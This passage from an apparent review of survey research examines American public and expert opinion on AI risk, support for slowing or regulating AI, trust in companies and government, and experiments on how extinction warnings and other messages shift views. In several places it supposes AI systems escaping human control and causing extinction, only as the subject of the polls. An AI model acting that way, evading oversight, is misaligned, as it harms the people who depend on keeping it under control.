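Even so, this panel looks more pessimistic than LEAP's. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion) happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Applied to the 62 per cent chance of it happening by 2050, that implies about 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability for one risk alone, out of 24, over a slightly shorter period and with a far higher threshold for deaths. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which LEAP's question left out, and part from Saeri and colleagues' use of means instead of medians. The rest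 presumably reflects who was on each panel and what they discussed.

### What researchers write and what they tick

AI researchers appear almost unconcerned about extinction when they are asked an open question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports that 3.4 per cent of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or jobs (7.1).

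The survey can't support that answer. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be in the more worried half of the field by AI Impacts' count. Yet if she is asked in an open question what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation", because she sees it every day and has no doubt that it is happening. A closed question raises reported concern about extinction, as it does in polls of the public, because a careful scientist who has to give a number may feel that zero claims too much.

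The percentages also depend on how the free-text answers were sorted. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, kept existential risk separate from alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0) and human disempowerment (1.0). If no answer was counted in more than one of these four categories, they total 10.4 per cent, almost as much as malicious use. Some of the answers about malicious use may also refer to catastrophes, as with Quinnipiac's question about misuse.

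### Does the public know too little, or want something else?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied gaps between public and expert judgements of risk with the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on several scales and researchers look for what drives the ratings. Laypeople tend to see more risk in hazards that inspire dread (those that could kill many people at once), are unfamiliar, or are beyond their control. Experts' ratings tend to follow expected deaths more closely. Brauner and colleagues note that people who see more benefit in technologies from nuclear power to GM food usually see less risk in them.

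Advanced AI does badly on all four counts for someone outside the industry. Knowledge might reduce the unfamiliarity, and views of self-driving cars are consistent with that. Both groups in Brauner's study thought these cars likely within ten years, but the public scored the risk to themselves at +36 and the academics at −11. Yet Pew's experts were as worried as the public about misinformation and bias, which they presumably understand better, so familiarity does not ease every worry. The groups differ even less on control, with 57 per cent of Pew's experts and 55 per cent of the public wanting more control over how AI is used in their lives.

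Brauner and colleagues' data allow a more direct test. They estimated how each person's overall verdict on AI depends on perceived risk and benefit, all on scales from −1 to +1:

academics: verdict = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: verdict = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

The public and the academics reach different verdicts because they expect different risks and benefits. The average verdict was −0.20 for the public and −0.04 for the academics. Putting the public's average perceptions (risk 0.35, benefit −0.05) into the academics' formula gives −0.20, the same as the public's verdict. Putting the academics' perceptions (0.19 and 0.15) into the public's formula gives about zero. The public also gives risk more weight relative to benefit than the academics do. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference, which looks like one of values, but it explains almost none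 of the gap in the average verdict.

That result is weaker evidence for the knowledge explanation than it seems, because the risk question was about risk "for yourself personally", and a call-centre worker and a professor of computer science can give different answers that are both correct. Usefulness also depends on the person. The academics thought AI was at least as likely to destroy many jobs as the public did, and saw about as much personal risk in it, yet they rated the prospect at +3 and the public rated it at −34. Loakman and Lin found a similar conflict of interest over copyright, and explaining how the systems work would not settle it. In their study, 31 per cent of practitioners, but only 4 per cent of the public, would let companies train AI on public data without the owners' explicit consent.

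Comparisons within each group are also evidence against the idea that the public and experts differ simply because the public knows less. Sixty per cent of Pew's university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private firms, and neither group is likely to know much less about AI than the other. Among Loakman and Lin's public respondents, the 30 per cent who worked in technology did not differ significantly from the rest, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

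Knowledge probably matters most for the extreme scenarios. Academics may have technical reasons to doubt that AI will destroy humanity within ten years. But Field's results suggest that people who know more about safety research tend to be more concerned. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert forecaster, and Brauner and colleagues cite evidence that experts predict only slightly better than laypeople.

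### Choosing the speakers

Because experts disagree about catastrophic risk, what the audience hears at a public meeting depends on which experts attend. If an organiser picks four speakers at random from a profession in which 40 per cent see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, there is about a one in six chance that all four will be on the same side of that threshold. The audience would then hear a consensus that does not exist. Safety researchers, who have studied the question most, made up about 9 per cent of Field's respondents, so a random panel of four from that pool would include none of them about two times in three. Reserving two of the four seats for safety researchers would ensure that they were included, but it would present the views of a small group as those of half the profession.

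Either choice is defensible, but the two could leave audiences with different opinions, so the speakers are part of the treatment being tested. A control group that hears no experts does not solve this problem, because comparing it with the participants shows only the effect of spending time with those particular speakers. To learn what dialogue does in general, researchers would have to randomly assign audiences to several panels with different mixes of speakers, and publish what each speaker believed about the risk beforehand.

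## What policies does the public support, and whom does it trust to carry them out?

In poll after poll, large majorities of Americans support restrictions on AI. Large majorities also distrust the companies and the government that would have to carry out those restrictions. It is harder to tell how much people would give up for them, because most pollsters ask about tradeoffs that few respondents would mind.

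### Standards, slowdowns and bans

In September 2026, 86 per cent of American adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and nine per cent were opposed. More people, 91 per cent, thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails", but that word could mean anything from parental controls to government licences.

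Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down for the same reason, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent preferred a faster one.

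In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent chose stopping or slowing it. Among people who took a side, those shares rise to 81 per cent (55 out of 68) in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 80 per cent (77 out of 96) in Quinnipiac's. The two polls probably found much the same opinion, but Ipsos's respondents had more room to avoid choosing.

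Other pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, which does not measure support for a policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said it was. YouGov (2026) found almost the same share before the summer.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | More caution (%) | About as now (%) | Less caution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Require independent safety standards, even if slower | 86 | not offered | 9 |
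| Quinnipiac, September, from El Balad | What pace AI companies should keep | 77 | 14 | 5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September, from The Straits Times | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55 | no figure | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 68 | 22 | 8 |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slow | 64 | 27 | 8 |
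| YouGov, May–June | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 65 | 22 | 1 |

About eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. This shows agreement on a goal that hardly anyone campaigns against, but it is weak evidence of which measures people would accept to reach it. About as many respondents gave the same importance to protecting workers, so someone can support strict rules on AI without thinking about catastrophe.

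CBS News reports that very few Americans think AI should stop completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent chose "stop", but that option lasted only until a safety evaluation, so those respondents did not necessarily want a permanent ban.

Support for slowing AI also predates the alarming news of 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey, 72 per cent wanted to slow development and 8 per cent to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). The wording differs from Quinnipiac's, but the balance of opinion is very similar.

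Democrats favour restriction more than Republicans do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77 and 53 per cent in the spring. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's poll the gap on pace was only 5 points (71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans), so the size of the gap depends on the pollster, the question or the month.

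### Costs that people would mind paying

Of the people asked about the standards with the phrase "even if it slows down AI development", 77 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop, so for them the phrase described a benefit, not a drawback. The 19 per cent who preferred the current pace or a faster one are a better test of whether people would accept a slowdown they didn't want. Since only 14 per cent of the whole sample did not support the standards, at least 5 per cent of adults, or about a quarter of that 19 per cent, supported them despite not wanting AI to slow down.

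Many pollsters have asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent thought it more important for the US to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Axios and Harris asked a similar question about businesses, mentioning the risk of mistakes but no rival country, and 77 per cent preferred caution while 23 per cent preferred speed (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). Mentioning China seems to make little difference, although only a split-sample experiment could confirm this.

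All three questions make caution sound attractive, since few people will say they are against being careful, being responsible or getting things right. A poll for the AI Policy Institute in June 2024 went further by describing the careful approach as one that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred this approach to moving as fast as possible. Some of them may have chosen it because the question mentioned terrorists.

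A question from the same institute's September 2023 survey is better because it includes both a policy and its possible drawback. Vox reports that 67 per cent of voters wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even though American companies might then fall behind China, and 14 per cent disagreed. The institute worded the China argument in five different ways, and a majority rejected it each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one wording, though it could still depend on premises that all five share. The survey also predates the most capable AI systems, which may have made falling behind seem more serious.

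Warnings that regulation will slow medical research would probably worry people more than warnings about jobs or growth, given what they expect AI to bring. In Annenberg's surveys, 12 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs and 58 per cent a negative one. For the economy, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent. A warning that regulation will reduce jobs or growth would therefore puzzle many respondents, who expect AI itself to do that. For medical research, however, 57 per cent expected a positive effect and only 16 per cent a negative one. Opinion on science also leaned positive in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, where 45.4 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9 per cent that it will make life worse (University of Wisconsin–Madison).

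A delay to new treatments is therefore the obvious drawback to test, and none of the questions above includes it. A conjoint experiment could vary the length of that delay, whether China also slows down, and which body enforces the rules.

### Faster than China, but slower than now

CBS News found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China but also want AI development to slow down. Quinnipiac's respondents held similar views. According to El Balad, 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading in innovation and 69 per cent thought it important for the US to keep competing with China, so at least half of the sample must have said both.

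These views conflict only if China keeps its present speed. Suppose American AI improves by ten units a year and Chinese AI by eight. If both countries halve their pace, progress slows and the US still improves faster than China. If only the US halves its pace, it improves by five units to China's eight, and someone who wants both slower progress and a faster US has to choose. Pollsters who ask about slowing down seldom say whether China would slow down too. There is some evidence that people like the idea of both countries slowing down. In the June 2024 poll, 50 per cent wanted the US to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible.

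Many people may also want to compete without caring much about winning. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The combined 77 per cent is close to Quinnipiac's 69, but nearly half of that group chose only "somewhat important". Among Republicans, 54 per cent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The figure was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30.

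Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12 per cent think the US is. To the first group, "faster than China" may mean catching up, which is hard to do while slowing down. If a pollster asked people to choose between slowing AI development and moving faster than China, the trade-off would be starkest for this group.

### Support after hearing both sides

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, concluded from a survey of 2,000 American adults that knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep". People who know little about a policy may approve of it because its name sounds sensible, then change their minds when they hear an objection.

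The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to address this problem. In its in-depth surveys, respondents read a briefing, then evaluate arguments for and against a proposal before giving their final verdict. The surveys are still questionnaires, so respondents cannot question experts or talk to one another.

In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation asked more than 40,000 people, nationally and in competitive states and districts, about policies on AI and other subjects. *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties agreed on most questions in every subject, and on 106 policies nationally. The researchers chose questions that had already won support from both parties in the in-depth surveys, so these totals are a poor guide to how often the parties agree in general. The result does suggest that support for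 the chosen policies held up against a set of counterarguments and in a fresh sample. The samples came from opt-in panels.

### Whom people trust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Three per cent trusted them a lot. Distrust was already widespread in 2023, when 82 per cent of voters in an AI Policy Institute survey did not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

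The public trusts the federal government only a little more. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lack confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly and 36 per cent have at least some, much the same as in 2023. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 57 per cent were confident. Some of this confidence presumably depends on who is in office and would shift to the other party's supporters if that party won an election.

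Sixty-eight per cent of adults in Annenberg's survey wanted more regulation than the government had provided. If the voters Fox surveyed are typical of all adults, at least 31 per cent of adults want more regulation but doubt that the federal government can regulate AI well.

Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. They may distrust the government less than the companies. Quinnipiac's word "independent" also raises support, because it lets each respondent imagine a body they trust. Support might fall once a bill names a real agency with a budget and a director whom the president appoints. The 86 per cent had supported a requirement, but on 29 September Trump and technology executives settled on voluntary measures, including independent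 evaluations of AI models, with no new binding federal rules.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. When asked to choose which party would handle it better, 42 per cent of voters chose the Democrats and 29 per cent the Republicans, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Thirteen per cent volunteered that there was no difference, and 16 per cent gave no opinion. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten said they trusted neither party. The gap between the polls suggests that many people pick a party only because the pollster asks them to. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own was better equipped to deal with AI.

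Americans are also divided about which level of government should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent the states. Yet the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, says that three surveys it ran in 2025 found overwhelming opposition in both parties to a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. People who want the federal government to lead may still want their states to be able to act if it does nothing, partly because confidence in the federal government is low.

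None of these figures measures trust in scientists, who would speak in most public dialogues. A general question about trust in scientists would be a poor substitute, because an AI scientist may work for a university or for the company whose product she is assessing.

### What predicts support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines how support for restrictions on AI varies with trust and perceived risk. It uses the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 1,099 American adults from several online panels answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for a slowdown was the average of three items about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI. Support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.79 for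 a slowdown and 4.71 for bans, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of trust predicts support when the others, and characteristics such as age and politics, stay the same. Every variable is in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically are from the average:

slowdown = 0.23 × trust in government − 0.27 × trust in companies − 0.37 × trust in AI

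bans = 0.20 × trust in government − 0.11 × trust in companies − 0.39 × trust in AI

Adding perceived risk, which covers extinction and harm to oneself, the country and future generations, raises the share of the variation that the model accounts for from 28 to 46 per cent for a slowdown and from 20 to 46 per cent for bans. The coefficient for perceived risk is 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans, larger than any of those for trust. Demographic characteristics and exposure to AI account for only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation on their own.

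Much of the apparent effect of trust in government on support for a slowdown or bans may be a belief that regulation is possible. Two of the three items in the trust measure are about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI, and someone can believe that without trusting them to use it well. When Bullock and colleagues used only the item about trust, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for a slowdown and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans.

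The simple correlation between that single item and support for a slowdown is negative, at −0.28. People who trust the government on AI also tend to trust the companies and the technology (correlations of 0.68 and 0.62), and people with that kind of trust see less need to slow down. More trust in government goes with slightly more support only when we hold trust in companies and AI constant. A politician who reads that trust in government raises support for regulation could easily miss that trusting citizens are among the least keen on a slowdown.

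If the coefficients were causal, dialogue that raised all three kinds of trust equally would make people less willing to restrain AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in each would change support for a slowdown by 0.23 − 0.27 − 0.37 = −0.41 standard deviations, or about −0.6 points on the seven-point scale.

But the coefficients do not establish causes, and Bullock and colleagues say that their data could not test for them. Policy views may shape trust, as when someone who dislikes regulation on principle decides that the companies must be trustworthy. A third factor, such as a general suspicion of new technology, could lower trust and raise support for bans without either affecting the other. The figures also compare different people at one time, and trusting and suspicious people differ in upbringing, politics and much else. They therefore do not show how a suspicious person's policy views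 would change if that person became more trusting.

Agreement bias may also inflate the role of perceived risk. All four risk items and all three ban items are statements that a worried person would accept, so people who tend to agree with any statement score high on both. The slowdown scale has one item with the opposite wording, which allows a check for this bias. The average score was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it. Without bias, the two should add up to 8, but they add up to 8.30, so the tendency to agree raised each by about 0.15. The average effect is small, but the tendency is much stronger in some people than in others, which could be one reason perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for a slowdown.

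An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give a randomly chosen group true information that improves their opinion of a regulator, such as its record in aviation, check that the group's trust in AI companies had not changed, and then ask all participants about AI rules. Researchers also need newer data. In 2023 conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, and the two groups did not differ on a slowdown, but Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to want regulation.

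### Does support change votes?

In Quinnipiac's late September survey, 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and some slowing down and one who wants to press ahead (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). That choice involves only AI, but real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and health care, and a Republican who wants guardrails is unlikely to vote for a Democrat to get them. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's report put AI among their top two issues.

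Suppose 71 per cent of voters prefer the cautious candidate, but only 6 per cent care enough about AI to switch parties over it. If that 6 per cent splits in the same proportion, about 4 per cent of the electorate would move toward caution and 2 per cent away from it. A net shift of 2 or 3 points could decide a close district, but it's far smaller than one might expect from hearing that seven in ten voters want guardrails.

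People feel more strongly about data centres. In Annenberg's summer survey, 44 per cent of Americans strongly opposed new ones in their area, and 5 per cent strongly supported them. WSHU reports that 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Malloy attributes the opposition to worries about the environment, noise and energy. A campaign against catastrophic risk might win some of these voters as allies, but they could lose interest once the developer builds somewhere else.

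Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, argued in the summer that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach to AI, because AI divides the parties less than most issues do (Annenberg Public Policy Center). By late September the Democrats led by 13 points on both AI and the cost of living, but 29 per cent of voters still chose neither party on AI, compared with 14 per cent on the cost of living.

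Signing a petition or giving money would be better evidence of commitment than a poll answer, because it takes more than stating an opinion. Bullock and colleagues say research on AI policy still needs measures of real-world behaviour. One cheap method would be to pay respondents a small bonus at the end of a survey and let them donate part of it to a group that campaigns for or against AI regulation. The amounts would be small, but the donations would show whether people who demand a halt to AI will give up any money to support regulation, which the 86 per cent figure does not show.

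## Do expert arguments and warnings change people's minds?

Hearing an expert speak for an hour can make people more worried about AI, at least immediately afterwards. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before and after it, audience members estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

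### The Harvard event

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after the event.

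The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, much more than the mean. People chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60 or 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. In this part of the scale, the median can therefore only stay the same or jump by 20 points. Suppose five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, giving a median of 50 and a mean of 54. If just one of them moves from 50 to 70, the median rises to 70 but the mean rises only to 58.

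At Harvard, 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. The mean is therefore a better guide than the median to how far the audience moved. Among the 35 who changed their answers, the answers rose by about 16 points on average.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
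|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew the least changed their estimates the most. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing.) All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't simply have more room to raise theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to weigh Kestin's objections, but only two of the ten changed their estimates, too few to draw conclusions about experts.

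Another problem is that the survey asked people how familiar they had been with the topic only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk may have decided that they had known very little, which would produce some of the pattern in the table. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tended to find larger effects among people less familiar with the topic in randomised experiments on science funding and satellite security.

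The audience was unusual. AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent when asked a similar question in 2023, though without the Harvard survey's instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Ninety-three per cent of the Harvard group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That share rose to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. These figures don't measure how people who doubt the danger, or who would never attend such a talk, would respond.

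There was also no control group. Little else is likely to have changed people's minds within an hour, but people may answer differently simply because they have just heard why they should worry, and anonymity removes only some of that pressure. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and take this as evidence that the changes were real, but a wish to agree with the speaker could also raise both answers. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little before, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a large increase after one evening with one speaker.

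Forty people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. They acknowledge most of these limits, but an independent team should repeat the study with other speakers.

Media coverage has produced a shift of similar size. The Existential Risk Observatory showed videos and other media items about AI risk to 500 people in ten groups of 50. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. This 6.8-point rise is close to Harvard's 6.4, though it started from a much lower level. An hour in person with the author did not clearly shift estimates more than a video did, but the audiences differed too much for a fair comparison of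 formats.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think experts do harm when they frighten people about extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* argues against dismissing extreme risks in this way. The editorial's argument depends partly on the testable claim that thinking about extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

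In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives have this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing style the same across groups, they used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times.

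The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of effects they tested. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

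One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment, which had more people, found a rise of 0.11 points. Its published significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Overall, the evidence is against distraction, but it is less uniform than the paper's title suggests.

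The experiments also tested individuals, who can rate every risk as highly as they like, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

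### Telling people what experts believe

A communicator can report how many experts hold a view instead of arguing for it. Climate communicators often do this, and people told that scientists agree about human-caused warming tend to move toward that view. AI researchers have no such agreement on extinction. Field found that they cluster into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

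Telling people honestly what experts think can make them less worried about AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that* tested several arguments for AI risk, and the argument from expert opinion lowered people's estimates of the risk. A reader commented that the argument had put the experts' figure at about 5 per cent, below what most people had guessed. If a group's average estimate were 26 per cent and everyone moved halfway toward 5, the average would fall to 15.5 per cent, even though anyone who started at 1 per cent would rise to 3.

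Messages based on the same expert survey can also give different impressions of the risk. The median estimate of 5 per cent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey sounds like a remote possibility, while the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent, around four in ten or more, sounds like a large, frightened minority. A split-sample experiment could measure how much the choice of figure matters, and could include a third message saying only that experts disagree. Some people might take the disagreement as a reason to ignore the risk, while others might be alarmed that experts cannot rule it out.

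Climate research is only a limited guide to which reaction would be more common. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists are less politicised. A message about AI experts might therefore provoke less partisan rejection than one about climate experts and still persuade fewer people.

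Forecasts attributed to experts have had a small effect on worry about jobs. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The forecasts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025).

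Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss when the researchers tested each date alone. They suggest that people found it more credible than the nearer dates. If so, an expert who warns of imminent disaster may fail to convince some people because the date seems too soon. People may find early dates more believable now than they did in 2024, however. The experiment was about unemployment, so it cannot show how people respond to a predicted date for extinction.

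### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Some people who want the public to act on catastrophic risk think experts should talk about other topics instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and colleagues, reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

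The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. People picked the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message's score measures how often people preferred it to the others.

"Strongest" therefore means most preferred. Respondents had to pick a strongest and a weakest message even if all four would have led them to sign a petition, or none would have. The extinction message could rank last and still move people to act. Testing this would have required a group that saw no message and a measure of what people did afterwards.

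Three messages are also a small sample of what an expert could say on a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might have done better, but that theme ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, which suggests that wording was not the only problem.

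Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or extinction, so the result does not apply to catastrophe in general, though it is sometimes read that way. According to the same reader's comment on the 500-person test, the two arguments that raised estimates most were both about people misusing AI. Experts who want to discuss mass death may therefore find audiences more receptive if they start with engineered diseases rather than AI escaping human control.

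Trippenbach and his colleagues attribute extinction's low score partly to its distance from people's own lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether making a risk feel closer changes what people want done about it. In their experiments, people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Writing the story made both issues feel closer than reading someone else's did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it moved policy attitudes by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, compared with 0.54 on satellites.

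Ashkinaze and colleagues used different attitude questions in the two experiments, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, making a risk feel close does not reliably increase support for acting on it. This weakens the explanation for extinction's low score and means experts can't rely on vivid personal stories to build support for regulation.

There is still a good case for stating the risk of extinction plainly. A campaign about children and chatbots may end with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing to stop a powerful system from escaping human control. Trippenbach and his colleagues acknowledge this danger. They hope anger about present harms will instead lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they say this depends on campaigners connecting the two. Campaigners can't do that without eventually explaining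 what the catastrophic risks are.

Jobs were the strongest theme, but although people in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about them, they rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs can therefore matter to people personally without giving them anything to demand from a government.

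It also matters whether experts are honest about what worries them. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, but talks only about unemployment because that message tests better. Her audience will judge her proposals by the lesser danger, and may reasonably reject a costly safety measure they would have accepted if they had known her real concern. If they later discover what she believed, they will have a good reason to distrust her. She can discuss jobs too, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that talking about extinction won't make her listeners care less about jobs. Honesty also means telling them that many of her colleagues disagree, even if that makes her warning less persuasive.

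### From changed minds to action

People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did.

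In the same experiment, attitudes and willingness to act moved in opposite directions. Before choosing a petition, some people read a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and a balanced one, which covered both benefits and harms, raised it by 4 points. But people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Perhaps hearing both sides persuades people that the issue needs attention but makes them less sure which petition to sign. An expert discussing catastrophe might have a different effect from a fictional politician discussing the economy.

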